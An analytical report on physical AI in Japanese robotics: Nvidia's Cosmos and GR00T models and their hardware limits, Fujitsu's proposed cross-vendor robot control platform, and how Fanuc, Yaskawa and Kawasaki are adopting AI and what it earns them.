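For a Fanuc arm, engineers would have to specify the joints, the camera layout and the scale of the movements, then train the model on recordings from that arm. They might not need many recordings per job. GR00T 2's average success rate on 50 tasks that were new to the robot rose from 40% to 95% after Nvidia gave it five demonstrations of each, less than three minutes of data per task. That is far fewer than the 2,535 recordings the team in Erlangen made for one task, but it assumes that the model has already seen a fair amount of general data from the same robot.

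Next, engineers connect the policy to a simulator in a closed loop. The simulator carries out each movement, computes the result and sends new images back to the policy, which has to deal with its own mistakes. Engineers get a success rate and a video of every failure before they risk damaging a real robot arm. Fanuc and Yaskawa are building Isaac and Omniverse into the software their customers use to test whole production lines this way. A policy that passes can still fail on the factory floor if the digital twin models friction incorrectly or leaves out a worker who leans over the bin.

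### Fitting the model into the robot

Jetson is Nvidia's range of small computers for robots and other machines. Fanuc and Yaskawa are adding Jetson modules to their controllers, and Nvidia presented Cosmos 3 Edge in Tokyo as a model for Jetson computers.

Memory is the first constraint. A computer normally stores each parameter of such a model in 16 bits, and there are eight bits in a byte, so the 4 billion parameters of Edge need

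4 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 8 billion bytes, or 8 GB

With 4 bits per parameter, they would need

4 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 2 billion bytes, or 2 GB

The real 16-bit file is slightly larger, at about 9 GB. The computer also needs working memory for the camera images, the network's intermediate results and the other programs on the robot. Jetson AI Lab's *Cosmos3 Edge* lists 32 GB of memory for the model.

The 2 GB figure is only theoretical for now. Storing a parameter in 4 bits means rounding it to one of 16 values, which can make a model less accurate, and Nvidia has tested this policy only at 16 bits. The policy may also need more than 2 GB to run. An older, smaller Nvidia model has 2 billion parameters, which should take up 1 GB at 4 bits, but it used about 5.8 GB when running, according to *NVIDIA Cosmos Reason2-2B Runs on Sub-$500 Jetson Orin Nano*.

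A machine that only has to interpret video can save memory by loading just the reasoner. The reasoner has 2.4 billion parameters, so it should need 4.8 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Centific (2026), a company that sells services based on Cosmos, measured about 5 GB.

Speed turns out to be the tighter limit. Each set of 32 movements lasts 2.13 seconds, so the computer has to produce the next set in less time than that. Nvidia published these measurements for the Edge policy:

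| Jetson module | Memory | Time to compute 2.13 seconds of movement | Fast enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5000 | 128 GB | 1.53 seconds | Yes |
| T4000 | 64 GB | 2.21 seconds | Just misses |
| T3000 | 32 GB | 2.63 seconds | No |
| T2000 | 16 GB | 5.20 seconds | No |

Nvidia got the T3000 figure by slowing down a larger module to imitate the T3000, and the real one may be slower. All four modules would keep up with a robot that needs five movements a second, but only the largest would keep up with one that needs 15. The July press release promoted the model particularly for the new T2000 and T3000, which is misleading for anyone who wants to control an arm at the speed of Nvidia's demonstration. Those two modules make more sense for interpreting video or for slower machines.

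Even on the T5000, an arm running in "real time" reacts to changes with a delay. Nvidia's sample program uses only the first 16 of the 32 movements in each set before it asks for new ones, so that the arm can correct itself more often. Those 16 movements last 1.07 seconds, but the next set takes 1.53 seconds to arrive, so the arm would have to pause. To move continuously, it has to use at least 23 movements from each set. If a bracket slips just after the cameras take their pictures, the arm will finish acting on the old images and may not respond for about three seconds. That is acceptable for sorting parts that mostly lie still, but much too slow for catching a falling part. The smaller model is also less capable than Nano, with a success rate of 22.9% on a set of simulated tasks, compared with Nano's 36.8%.

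### Slow reasoning, fast motors

Engineers usually divide a robot's work into layers that run at different speeds, because no single model is good at both planning a job and reacting to a touch. In Centific's test, the Edge reasoner took 2.3 seconds to answer a question about one image. A gripper moving at a modest 10 centimetres a second covers 23 centimetres in that time.

The top layer is a reasoning model that decides what to do next, such as clearing the housings before the brackets, and checks whether each step worked. This may take seconds. The middle layer, a policy, turns the current step into movements. A fast version of GR00T 2 takes about 124 milliseconds to make each prediction, or roughly eight a second, and the gripper moves 1.2 centimetres during each one. The bottom layer is the ordinary robot controller, which adjusts the motors hundreds of times a second. The arms in Erlangen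 needed 500 commands a second, or one for every 0.2 millimetres of movement at the same gripper speed.

The controller can run so fast because its job is simple and doesn't involve recognizing objects such as a bracket. It compares the position of each joint with the target and corrects the difference, and it can stop the arm if the force is too high.

Nvidia's first GR00T model, from 2025, combined two of these layers in one system. A vision-language model interpreted the scene, and a second network generated continuous movements. With GR00T 2, a separate reasoning model does the planning and checking, while GR00T carries out the movements and recovers from small errors.

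General-purpose models have recently put this division in doubt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which wasn't designed specifically for robots, completed 74.8% of tasks with a simulated arm on RoboLab, the same test on which Cosmos 3 Nano scored 36.8%. But it took 18.56 seconds to compute each response. That delay is acceptable in a simulator, and a robot picking brackets from a bin could tolerate it with some loss of output, but it is too long for work on a moving conveyor belt. For now, this favours using general models as planners that direct a faster policy. If general models become a hundred times faster, there will be much less reason to have a separate robot model, although factories will still want the controller.

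### "About a day" and "six times faster"

Nvidia said in July that developers can adapt Cosmos 3 Edge to a particular robot, vehicle, sensor or environment "in about a day". The press release doesn't specify what hardware or how much data this requires, or how well the adapted model must perform. The figure most plausibly refers to how long the training program runs.

Nvidia's tutorial for the DROID policy gives a training time of about 68 hours on 256 of Nvidia's GB200 processors. That is some 17,400 processor-hours, or almost two years on a single GB200. The tutorial gives the length of the run inconsistently, as 60,000 training steps in the text and 10,000 in the table of settings. If 60,000 steps took 68 hours, 10,000 would take about 11, so a day may be realistic for a short run on a very large cluster. A company that starts from a finished policy and has only a few hours of its own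 recordings should need far less computing. These figures exclude the time to make the recordings, build the digital twin and test the result. In Erlangen, the work on site alone took about two weeks.

The other number is about software for video agents, not robot arms. Nvidia's Metropolis is used to build these agents, which are programs that watch camera feeds, answer questions about them and raise alerts. Nvidia's head of robotics, Deepu Talla, said in a press briefing that the new version cuts development time "by at least six times compared to before", according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Metropolis speeds creation of Cosmos-powered vision AI agents*. It comes with more than 80 "skills", which are instructions and tools that let a coding agent do much of the data labelling, model training and deployment.

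The sixfold figure therefore measures developers' time. If a video agent for the bin area used to take 3,000 hours to build, it should now take 500 or fewer. This doesn't make the finished agent run faster or a robot learn faster. Nvidia published no comparison of two teams, and "before" might mean the previous version of Metropolis or working without coding agents. In the second case, much of the gain would come from the coding agents, and a manufacturer could get that part with another company's video software.

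## What would the Fujitsu-led control platform do?

Fujitsu wants its collaborative control platform to let robots from different makers work together, following instructions from ordinary business software. A hospital's prescription system, for instance, could send a robot to the pharmacy without anyone programming the trip. In July the platform was still a proposal, although Fujitsu was already developing software with much the same purpose.

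### Why mixed robots are hard to connect

Suppose the factory with the mixed bin uses a Fanuc arm to pick out brackets, a Yaskawa arm to fit them into housings and a Kawasaki arm to load the finished units onto a cart. Programmers have traditionally used languages called TP and Karel for Fanuc's arms, Inform for Yaskawa's and AS for Kawasaki's.

The controllers even describe positions differently. If a gripper points straight down with a 30-degree twist, a Fanuc controller gives its orientation as (180, 0, 30). A Kawasaki controller applies its three angles about different axes, so it could give the same orientation as (−150, 180, 0). If someone copied the Fanuc numbers into the Kawasaki program, the gripper would point straight up.

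Robots also differ in their error codes, their safety signals and how they report that a job is finished. Factories therefore hire integrators, specialist firms that write custom code for each installation. A company with four business systems and six types of robot could need up to 24 separate connections (4 × 6). With one common interface, it would need 10 (4 + 6). The actual reduction would be smaller, because few companies link every system to every robot, and a special gripper or sensor may still need its own code.

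### The layers

Fujitsu's release is more detailed about what the platform is for than about its design, but the proposal falls fairly naturally into four layers.

The top layer is planning. Software takes orders, stock levels or medical instructions from the customer's business systems and works out which jobs the robots should do, and when. Fujitsu knows this layer best. In August 2025 it presented AI agents for hospitals, built with Nvidia's software and meant to shorten patients' waits and free staff for essential work (Fujitsu, 2025). In December it described a gateway that connects AI agents from different vendors while protecting each company's confidential data (Fujitsu, 2025). Rival robot makers would presumably want that protection.

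Simulation and prediction sit below planning. Engineers would use Nvidia's simulation tools to train robots and test plans before installing anything. Once the robots are running, the platform also needs short-range predictions of what nearby people and machines are about to do. *Modeling interactions between people, objects, and robots in space* presents a system that Fujitsu has been developing separately for this purpose. The system combines images from fixed cameras and the robots' own cameras to build a scene graph, a three-dimensional map that also records how the people and objects in it are interacting. A robot could then slow down for a trolley that is still around the corner. Fujitsu argues that other companies build world models only from the viewpoint of a single robot, which is a reasonable point about crowded buildings, but it gives no accuracy figures for its own predictions.

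The next layer, a set of shared software and hardware interfaces, would translate a planned job into something each make of robot can carry out. In April Fujitsu (2026) announced a research centre with Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and described a product in development, Kozuchi Physical OS, which coordinates several robots and other systems according to operational instructions. The product is probably the starting point for the July proposal because the two are so similar, although Fujitsu didn't mention it in its July release.

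At the bottom is each maker's own controller, so Fanuc's would still drive the motors of a Fanuc arm and enforce its limits.

The hardest design question is how detailed the shared instructions should be. A platform that sends whole tasks, such as "take this box to the seventh floor", can tolerate a delay of a second or two, and robot makers would have to reveal little about how their machines work. A learned policy for the mixed bin produces a stream of small movements. To pass those through a shared interface, each maker would have to let outside software steer its arm continuously and agree on who is responsible for stopping it. Fujitsu hasn't specified which approach it intends to use.

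### From prescription to delivery

Fujitsu and Kawasaki have described the hospital example most fully. In *Kawasaki begins business study with Fujitsu*, Kawasaki Heavy Industries writes that the two companies want to connect robots to hospital systems such as electronic medical records. Instructions from those systems would trigger an optimised plan, which robots would carry out by moving medicines and specimens around the building.

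Suppose a doctor on the seventh floor orders an antibiotic at 1.50 p.m. for a patient who needs it at 2.30. The planning layer receives the order from the medical record and creates a delivery job. It finds that a robot is due to take blood samples from the seventh floor to the laboratory at 2.20, and assigns the delivery to the same robot, which brings the medicine up before collecting the samples.

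The prediction layer estimates how long the trip will take. If the cameras show visitors crowding around the main lift, the software might choose the service lift or send the robot five minutes earlier. The shared interface converts the plan into commands for that model of robot and for the lift. The robot's own controller drives it, keeps it in the corridor and stops it if a child runs in front, without waiting for commands from the layers above.

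In a simple version, at least, a pharmacist would still load the medicine and a nurse would take it out. The robot would then report the delivery through the interface to the planning layer, which would close the job. These reports matter as much as the instructions sent to the robot. If the service lift breaks down, the planning layer has to receive that information in time to send another robot or ask a person to carry the antibiotic upstairs.

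Hospitals can already get some of this without the platform. Keio University Hospital in Tokyo has used Kawasaki's delivery robot FORRO since 1 April 2025, according to Keio University's *Launch of a Partner Robot to Work Alongside Healthcare Professionals* (2025), so the controller layer works well enough for daily service in at least one hospital. Fujitsu would mainly add the automatic link from the medical record and coordination with other robots and equipment. Kawasaki also wants AI agents to receive and guide outpatients. This would use the same hospital systems but need much less machinery.

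The hospital plan is a sensible first case because moving a closed box along a corridor avoids the problem of gripping unfamiliar objects. But it is a poor test of whether rivals' robots can work together, because Kawasaki is the only one of the three robot makers with a stated role in it. Fujitsu could complete the plan without connecting any Fanuc or Yaskawa machines.

### Factories and warehouses

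In factories, Fujitsu proposes to optimise the plan for the whole site and let machines adapt to conditions on the floor. If a customer needs more housings, the planning layer could change the order of production, have a mobile robot bring another bin and tell the picking arm to pick housings before brackets. In Fanuc's release, Fujitsu's chief executive, Takahito Tokita, also includes quality control and maintenance in the proposal. The platform might then give lighter work to an arm whose motor shows signs of wear until a technician can replace the part.

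The proposal for shops and warehouses is narrower. Software would use live sales and stock figures to plan logistics, and robots would move the goods. If a shop is about to run out of bottled water, the warehouse robots could bring pallets of water to the loading bay first. Much of the benefit would come from better planning, which a warehouse could also use with human drivers.

### How open is "open"?

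Fujitsu promises both "standardization" and openness. Its Japanese release uses a weaker term than "standardization", *kyōtsūka*, which roughly means "making common". Readers of the English version might expect a formal standard like those the International Organization for Standardization publishes, but the Japanese wording would fit a platform that the participants simply share.

The English and Japanese versions also differ on who would provide the platform. In the English version, Fujitsu will offer an open platform "for participating companies and research institutions". In the Japanese version, Fujitsu will offer it together with companies and institutions that support the idea, which gives them a larger role in running it. Kawasaki writes that Fujitsu aims to make the platform widely available.

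Fujitsu hasn't published a licence, a price or membership rules, so it's unclear whether a foreign competitor such as ABB could connect its robots on equal terms, or whether a small integrator could use the interfaces without paying. "Open" might mean that anyone can read and change the code, or only that Fujitsu will accept any customer who signs a contract.

Fujitsu also calls the platform "sovereign", which in these announcements means that a company or country controls its own data, models and computing. Fujitsu's stated reason for this is the risk of cyberattacks, system-wide failures and leaks of confidential information. Sovereignty can conflict with openness. For example, a hospital that keeps all its records on its own computers has more control over them, but an outside robot maker will find it harder to learn why a delivery failed.

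### What already exists

Engineers have several ways to connect machines from different makers, and most of them are free to use.

| Existing option | What it connects | What a typical message contains | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROS 2 | Programs that run a robot | Joint angles and the times to reach them | Planning from business data; a driver for each maker's controller |
| OPC UA | Machines and factory software | A motor's temperature, or which program is running | Deciding what several robots should do together |
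| VDA 5050 | Fleet software and mobile robots | A route, with actions such as picking up a load | Robot arms; choosing which robot goes |
| Open-RMF | Fleets of mobile robots, lifts and doors | A delivery request, or a planned path through a corridor | Arm movements; the link to each hospital's records |

ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, is open-source software that gives robot programs a common way to exchange messages. OPC UA is an international standard for industrial data, with an added specification for robots. Germany's car industry association developed VDA 5050 to let factories run mobile robots from several suppliers under one fleet system. Open-RMF is open-source software that grew out of a project for hospitals in Singapore, so Fujitsu's medicine delivery is not a new idea.

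There are also commercial products such as ROBO-HI, a Japanese platform for robots from different vendors that has been in development since 2019. The head of the company behind it compares it to Windows 95, and complains that robots are still stand-alone devices that are difficult to use (The Worldfolio, 2025). If he is right after six years of work, a common interface isn't enough to make companies adopt it.

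Fujitsu could add three things to these options. It could maintain a connection to the business software it already sells, so that integrators wouldn't have to build one for each site, as they often do now. It could also combine arms, mobile robots and fixed cameras in one prediction of what will happen on the site. And it could take responsibility for the whole installation, which matters to a hospital that doesn't employ robotics engineers.

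The platform will be more useful if Fujitsu builds it on the existing standards, because a completely new interface would give integrators one more to support. In the July release, Fanuc's president, Kenji Yamaguchi, says his company's robots support ROS 2 and the programming language Python, and Yaskawa's Ogawa writes that his company is extending its ROS 2 support. Fujitsu's description of the platform doesn't name ROS 2 or any of the other three standards.

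### Would rivals share?

Robot makers have a commercial reason to keep their systems separate. A factory whose engineers know Fanuc's programming language and keep Fanuc's spare parts is likely to buy another Fanuc arm. A common interface makes it easier for the factory to choose a Yaskawa arm instead, or to demand a discount. If this competition cut a maker's profit per arm by 15%, the maker would have to sell about 18% more arms to earn the same total profit (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18). Fanuc's robot sales are about one and a half times Yaskawa's, so Fanuc probably has more existing customers to lose.

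The argument for sharing is that it might expand the market by more than 18%. Small factories and hospitals often buy no robots, partly because integration costs too much, and a robot maker loses nothing by making it easier for them to start. Fujitsu also argues that no company can develop and spread this technology alone. That seems true of the planning layer, since neither Fanuc nor Yaskawa sells hospital-record or stock-control systems on Fujitsu's scale.

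Fanuc and Yaskawa have also already given up some of their exclusivity by supporting ROS 2, so they would give up little more by supporting a shared interface for whole tasks. Japanese makers tried something similar in 1999, when the Japan Robot Association began work on ORiN, a common way for computer programs to communicate with different makers' controllers. ORiN still exists, but it didn't end custom integration.

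Sharing data is harder, as it is in the Cosmos Coalition. Recordings from a robot arm can reveal how its maker controls force and how often the arm fails, and the customer may refuse to let the recordings leave the factory. Fanuc writes that it is exploring joint use of Fujitsu's AI infrastructure, which draws on high-quality data from the shop floor, but doesn't offer to share such data with Yaskawa or Kawasaki. The government seems to expect companies to need some help with this, as Japan's *AI Robotics Strategy* (2026) has a section on a framework for circulating data to build robot foundation models.

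Yaskawa is also working with SoftBank on a separate development platform for physical AI, so it can wait to see which partner offers better terms. The most likely result is therefore a fairly narrow agreement, in which the makers accept tasks from Fujitsu's software and report when they are done, while each keeps its detailed control methods and most of its data to itself. That would be enough for the hospital case and much warehouse work, but it wouldn't give the three companies a shared policy for picking parts from a bin.

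### Has the first phase arrived?

The companies described the platform's status inconsistently from the start. Kawasaki wrote that Fujitsu "is developing" the interfaces, while Nvidia wrote only that Fujitsu was "exploring the development" of the platform. Fujitsu wrote that it would draw up a technology and business roadmap, beginning with the talks, so there was no agreed roadmap in July.

The executives nevertheless promised a first phase by the end of 2026, according to *Fujitsu and leading Japanese robotics companies to use Nvidia technology* (Kageyama, 2026). As of early December, it is unclear whether Fujitsu has delivered that phase, finished the roadmap, started a pilot or formed a joint venture. The readily available coverage dates from July, but the lack of later reports is only weak evidence of a delay, because companies often keep business talks and early trials private.

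Fujitsu has given a slightly firmer date for related work. It plans to start adding the Carnegie Mellon research to Kozuchi Physical OS during its 2026 financial year, which ends in March 2027, but it could do that without any agreement with the robot makers.

"First phase" could also mean almost anything, including a signed plan for further talks. It could plausibly be a trial that connects one hospital's medical records to a few FORRO robots, since Kawasaki Robotics is starting with healthcare at its San Jose centre. Fujitsu would show more by publishing the interface, or by running a Fanuc arm and a Yaskawa arm on the same production line from one plan.

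## What are Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki each building?

All three robot makers have AI projects that don't depend on Fujitsu's platform. Fanuc is making its ordinary robot arms work with other companies' AI, Yaskawa sells a separate range of robots with built-in AI computers, and Kawasaki is concentrating on hospitals. Fanuc has reported AI-related orders in the thousands, but that is only a few per cent of the robots it ships in a year.

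| Company | On sale or in regular use | Demonstrated or on trial | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanuc | Arms that take commands from ROS 2 and Python programs | An AI agent from Google directing several arms; folding T-shirts with Nvidia's GR00T | Standard packages of AI software; research with Google DeepMind |
| Yaskawa | MOTOMAN NEXT | An office robot and the handling of soft objects, both with SoftBank | More powerful joints for humanoid robots |
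| Kawasaki | FORRO delivery robot; hinotori surgical robot, which a surgeon controls | Nyokkey and Nurabot, hospital robots with arms | AI support for a patient's whole hospital stay; Corleo, a robot to ride |

### Fanuc: arms for other companies' AI

Fanuc began as a division of Fujitsu in 1956 and became independent in 1972, according to The Next Web's *Google is doing to factory robots what Android did to phones*. For decades, customers mostly programmed its robots in Fanuc's own languages. In December 2025, Fanuc (2025) announced support for an open platform. It published the source code of its ROS 2 driver, the program that translates ROS 2 messages into commands for a Fanuc controller. It also let customers run Python programs and send the robot high-speed commands from an outside computer. Fanuc's robots include small arms that lift 3 kg and large ones that lift 2.3 tonnes.

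ROS 2 and Python mainly save programmers time, because university laboratories and AI start-ups already use them. The high-speed commands matter more for a learned policy, which has to send a stream of new targets and can't work through an interface that only starts stored routines. Fanuc has published the driver but keeps the control technology behind it proprietary, so "open" here means that outsiders have a good interface to the robots.

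Fanuc has also linked ROBOGUIDE, its simulation software, to Nvidia's Isaac Sim. At a Tokyo exhibition in December 2025, it showed how to import a robot's simulated motion from ROBOGUIDE into Isaac Sim, according to Fanuc (2026). This is useful because ROBOGUIDE calculates how a Fanuc arm will move, while Isaac Sim can add realistic camera images and the physics of loose parts. An engineer using a generic model of the arm might train a policy on movements the real arm can't quite reproduce.

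### The agreement with Google

On 13 May 2026 Fanuc announced a collaboration with Google that covers three separate pieces of work, and they are at quite different stages.

Fanuc's most visible AI project is an agent that runs on Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for businesses. The agent interprets a spoken or written instruction, matches it with the camera images, and directs the robots. Fanuc (2026) describes a cell in which the agent coordinates ordinary industrial robots and collaborative robots, which can work near people without a fence. In the business magazine Toyo Keizai, Yamashita (2026) describes a demonstration in the showroom at Fanuc's headquarters, where the system reads a handwritten note asking for a "black screw" or a "grey bolt" and a robot sets out the right parts on a tray.

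Reading the note is the easier task for a current AI model. Fanuc's more valuable claim is that users no longer need to program the exact shapes or positions of parts. That would remove the 30 to 45 minutes per part that the user at Mercedes-Benz spent marking grips. But Fanuc's announcements include no success rate or picking speed. A factory manager whose robots already get 99% of picks right with prepared grips would want both numbers before changing anything.

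Fanuc's robots also now work with Flowstate, a web-based development tool from Google's robotics company Intrinsic. Customers can use it without the Gemini agent. Engineers can build an application in Flowstate with much less specialised code, then test it before running it on the robot. Flowstate also works with arms from other makers, including KUKA and Universal Robots, which benefits customers more than Fanuc.

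The third part is research. Fanuc has joined a programme in which selected companies test Gemini Robotics, Google DeepMind's foundation models for robots. On its page about the collaboration, Fanuc describes combining its industrial expertise and "physical data" with these models. It isn't clear what data this includes, or whether Google may use it to improve models that Fanuc's competitors can also buy.

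Fanuc promised that all its robots would work with Intrinsic's platform, but a factory would still have to add cameras and computers, connect them and test the result. The Next Web therefore overstates the immediate effect when it describes the agreement as giving new abilities to the 1.1 million Fanuc robots already in factories. Many older robots weld the same seam all day, so a conversational interface wouldn't be useful for them.

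According to Yamashita, Fanuc declined an exclusive offer from Google and is also working with Amazon's cloud business. Two days after the Google announcement, Fanuc presented its latest work with Nvidia, which included a robot system built on Nvidia's Jetson Thor computer and an arm that had learned to fold T-shirts by imitating people, using GR00T N. Folding T-shirts is a good test of a learned policy, but few of Fanuc's customers need robots for that task.

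### Yaskawa: a robot with a second computer

Yaskawa started earlier and took a different approach. It began selling MOTOMAN NEXT, a robot with an Nvidia graphics processor as standard, about two years before its February 2026 investor briefing. At the briefing, the company said the robot can judge a situation instead of repeating a program.

Yaskawa's MOTOMAN NEXT keeps the company's ordinary robot controller, called the robot control unit, and adds an autonomous control unit. The autonomous control unit is a Jetson Orin NX that runs Linux, according to USA Automation's *MOTOMAN NEXT*. Developers can install their own software on it in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. They don't have to modify the program that drives the motors, so a crash in new vision software, for example, shouldn't disable the basic controls.

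Sensors send information about the surroundings to Yaskawa's own AI models, which generate a motion program. The joints carry it out with servo motors that Yaskawa also makes. This sounds closer to the camera-based bin-picking systems at Mercedes-Benz than to π0.5 in Erlangen, which produced the arm's movements directly in short runs. A customer could still install a learned policy on the same computer, but it would have to be small, because Jetson Orin NX modules have at most 16 GB of memory, half of what Jetson AI Lab lists for Cosmos 3 Edge.

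Suitable jobs include finding a path around obstacles, and sorting and boxing items of different colours and shapes, according to The Robot Report. Yaskawa's brochure includes arms for loads of 12 and 30 kg, with a force sensor in every joint and a colour-and-depth camera in the body. An integrator would otherwise have to buy and connect such parts separately. Yaskawa also supplies a simulator based on Isaac Sim, and its *Motoman NEXT* page advertises digital-twin tools with no recurring licence fee.

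By February, about 100 projects using MOTOMAN NEXT were under way in fields such as pharmaceuticals and food. These two fields are sensible places to start because food varies in shape and both industries handle many small batches. But a project may be anything from a feasibility test to a working production line, and Yaskawa described them as moving towards practical use.

### Yaskawa and SoftBank

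In December 2025, Yaskawa and SoftBank agreed to work together, beginning with a robot for offices. They split the computing between the robot and a server at the edge of SoftBank's mobile network. A model on the server uses information from the building's systems and what the robot sees to decide on the task, and a model on the robot generates the movements. Nvidia's robots also separate slow reasoning from fast movement, but here a telephone company supplies the reasoning.

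SoftBank has a network and data centres full of processors, and robots would give it another market for computing time. The arrangement gives Yaskawa access to larger models than a Jetson could run. Its weakness is its reliance on the network connection. An office robot looking for a lost phone can stop for a few seconds when the network is slow, but a packing line that stops for a few seconds every hour loses output.

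By July 2026, the two companies had demonstrated a system for soft objects, which is closer to what Yaskawa's factory customers need than office errands are. SoftBank could also become an awkward partner, because it agreed in October 2025 to buy the robot business of ABB, one of Yaskawa's main competitors.

Yaskawa is also investing in humanoid robots. It bought the start-up Tokyo Robotics in 2025 and has been developing actuators, the motorised units that move a robot's joints. It wants to sell them inside MOTOMAN NEXT and Tokyo Robotics' humanoids. Actuators suit Yaskawa's business, which earns nearly as much from motors and drives as from robots. The company could make money from actuators for humanoids even if an American or Chinese company supplied the AI.

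### Kawasaki: the hospital first

Kawasaki's most mature hospital robot is FORRO, a wheeled machine that delivers medicines and specimens at Keio University Hospital. It has no arms, so people load and unload it. Nyokkey, a wheeled robot with two arms, can in principle also handle the objects. Kawasaki and the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Foxconn developed this design into Nurabot, a nursing assistant that began trials at Taichung Veterans General Hospital in Taiwan in April 2025. Foxconn, which supplies much of the AI, has estimated that the robot could cut nurses' workload by up to 30%. The actual reduction may be smaller, because carrying things is only one part of nursing and a robot that needs help at a closed door can create work.

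In May 2026 Kawasaki opened its physical AI centre in San Jose, with a different collaboration theme for each partner:

- **Nvidia:** new products that combine AI and robots, starting with healthcare
- **Analog Devices:** robots that use voice recognition and sensors to do a wider range of tasks
- **Microsoft:** cloud computing and AI services that keep working reliably at scale
- **Fujitsu:** links between hospitals' business systems, robots and AI

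Kawasaki Heavy Industries' *Kawasaki Collaborates with NVIDIA, Analog Devices, Microsoft, and Fujitsu* (2026) gives no budget or delivery date for any of these, but the partners do supply technology that Kawasaki doesn't make. A hospital robot needs sensors from a company like Analog Devices and records from a system like Fujitsu's.

The hospital plan includes surgery, for which Kawasaki already has a robot, hinotori, through Medicaroid, its joint venture with the medical-equipment company Sysmex. A surgeon controls the robot's arms from a console. Kawasaki has not described in detail what AI would add. Its president, Yasuhiko Hashimoto, said at the opening that the aim was to support human judgement and action, not to replace people. The British company CMR Surgical is using a medical version of Nvidia's Cosmos to train and test software for its surgical robot before any clinical use. Something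 similar would be a modest and realistic start for Kawasaki.

Kawasaki's plans for shipbuilding are much vaguer. When it listed the industries it would turn to beyond healthcare, it named semiconductors, cars and new kinds of mobility, but not shipbuilding. It does count its shipyards among the sites where it has collected operating data and know-how over many years. Welding inside a hull would suit physical AI well, because steel plates never fit together perfectly and the space is cramped.

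Fanuc has the more concrete product. Shipbuilders asked it for an arm that workers could carry, so it developed the CRX-3iA, which weighs 11 kg and lifts 3 kg. Fanuc's *Q&A Summary of the Telephone Conference on Financial Results* (2026) reports very strong interest from shipyards. The arm's main attraction is its low weight, and it would be useful without any AI.

Kawasaki is developing Corleo, a four-legged machine about the size of a large motorcycle that a person rides by shifting their weight. A 150cc hydrogen engine generates its power. According to *Kawasaki Heavy ties up with Nvidia on physical AI*, Corleo is the first product for which Kawasaki will use Nvidia's simulation tools under the new partnership. Kawasaki hopes to use it at Expo 2030 in Riyadh and sell it by 2035. Simulated practice has worked better for walking than for handling objects, so Corleo's development may go more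 smoothly than a robot nurse's.

### How much business is physical AI bringing in?

Fanuc has published the most of the three. It received orders for more than 1,000 CRX collaborative robots in the last quarter of 2025, after it introduced its physical AI system, and customers were also asking about projects that would need several thousand. In April the company reported that these projects were steadily becoming orders. However, FANUC's *Q&A Summary of the Telephone Conference* (2026) adds that the company doesn't separately count robots sold purely because of physical AI, and that customers had other reasons for some of the orders.

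Yamashita said orders related to physical AI had reached several thousand by September. Fanuc ships more than 100,000 robots a year, so if "several thousand" means 3,000 to 5,000, the orders equal 3% to 5% of annual shipments. Robots bring in 44.1% of Fanuc's sales, so at average prices the orders would be worth about 1% to 2% of the company's annual sales. The share added by physical AI could be lower, since customers might have bought some of these robots anyway.

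Fanuc (2026) told investors in July that most uses of physical AI were still at the trial stage. A few large customers probably account for most of the thousands of robots ordered, while most of the separate projects are still trials. Fanuc had said in April that large orders were easier to win from major customers, because the technology takes expertise and preparation. For smaller companies, it is working with integrators on ready-made packages.

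Fanuc's business is booming for other reasons. Fanuc's (2026) order figures for April to June show robots growing much more slowly than the company's other products:

| Division | Orders, April–June 2025 | Orders, April–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory automation, mainly controls for machine tools | 55.0 billion yen | 90.2 billion yen | +63.8% |
| Robots | 90.6 billion yen | 97.9 billion yen | +8.1% |
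| Production machines | 29.0 billion yen | 57.6 billion yen | +98.3% |
| Service | 31.2 billion yen | 36.3 billion yen | +16.2% |
| Total | 205.9 billion yen | 281.9 billion yen | +36.9% |

Robots contributed 7.3 billion of the 76 billion yen increase, or about a tenth. So far, the AI boom has helped Fanuc mostly by increasing demand for machining metal parts. Fanuc attributes much of the demand for machine-tool controls in China to chips for data centres, AI servers, electronics, electric vehicles and parts for humanoid robots. Some customers also ordered early because deliveries had slowed.

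Fanuc's profit for April to September rose to 112.6 billion yen, according to dpa-AFX's *Fanuc Corporation Announces Increase In H1 Bottom Line* (2026), and in November Grimm's *Fanuc liefert, die Börse zögert* (2026) reported record sales and a much higher forecast. Neither result is good evidence that physical AI is selling, and neither is the growth in orders across the industry. Orders at members of the Japan Robot Association (JARA) rose 46.6% in July to September, to a record 325.4 billion yen, but machines that place components on circuit boards led the growth in exports, according to JARA's *四半期統計（2026年7～9月期）* (2026).

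Revenue from Yaskawa's 100 projects is harder to estimate. If each led to sales of five robots at 10 million yen apiece, they would bring in 5 billion yen. That is 2% of Yaskawa's 247.0 billion yen in robot revenue for the year to February 2026, and about 0.9% of its total revenue. The price and number of robots are only assumptions, but the projects would have to be far larger for MOTOMAN NEXT to become a major part of the business.

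The best available figure for Kawasaki is its planned investment, which analysts at Morgan Stanley MUFG noted would rise by about 10 billion yen in the year to March 2027, including money for robots. The increase is 0.4% of Kawasaki's annual revenue, and only some of it is for AI. Fanuc is investing 90 million dollars in a robot factory in Pontiac, Michigan, but it currently has spare capacity for robots and would consider further new buildings only if physical AI spread faster than it expects.

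### Why open a closed controller?

A closed controller used to be a good way to keep customers, but it becomes a handicap when the most useful new software comes from outside the company. A start-up with a promising control policy has a few engineers and wants to test it on a robot this month. If connecting to a Fanuc arm takes six months of negotiation, the start-up will write its software for another arm, and factories that want the software will buy that arm.

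Kenichiro Abe, who runs Fanuc's robot research and development, told Yamashita that he hadn't expected customers to be so pleased with the company's move to open up. Many of them brought specific problems they wanted to solve. Opening up also means Fanuc doesn't have to guess which AI company will win. The best models change every few months, while a factory may keep an arm for more than ten years, so selling an arm that can work with next year's model is much safer.

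The Japanese government is pushing in the same direction. Its *AI Robotics Strategy* argues that companies now compete on AI models, data, computing and the ability to manufacture and install robots at scale, as well as on robot performance. It offers support for open development platforms with common interfaces and data formats.

Fanuc risks ending up like a maker of Android phones, a comparison The Next Web develops at length. Other companies make most Android phones, but all of them run Google's software, and the manufacturers compete largely on hardware and price. If engineers build their applications in Flowstate, they can replace a Fanuc arm with a KUKA one and keep most of their work. Google would also learn from robots of every make, while Fanuc would learn only from its own. Hiroshi Lockheimer, who represented Google at the signing ceremony with Fanuc, used to run Android.

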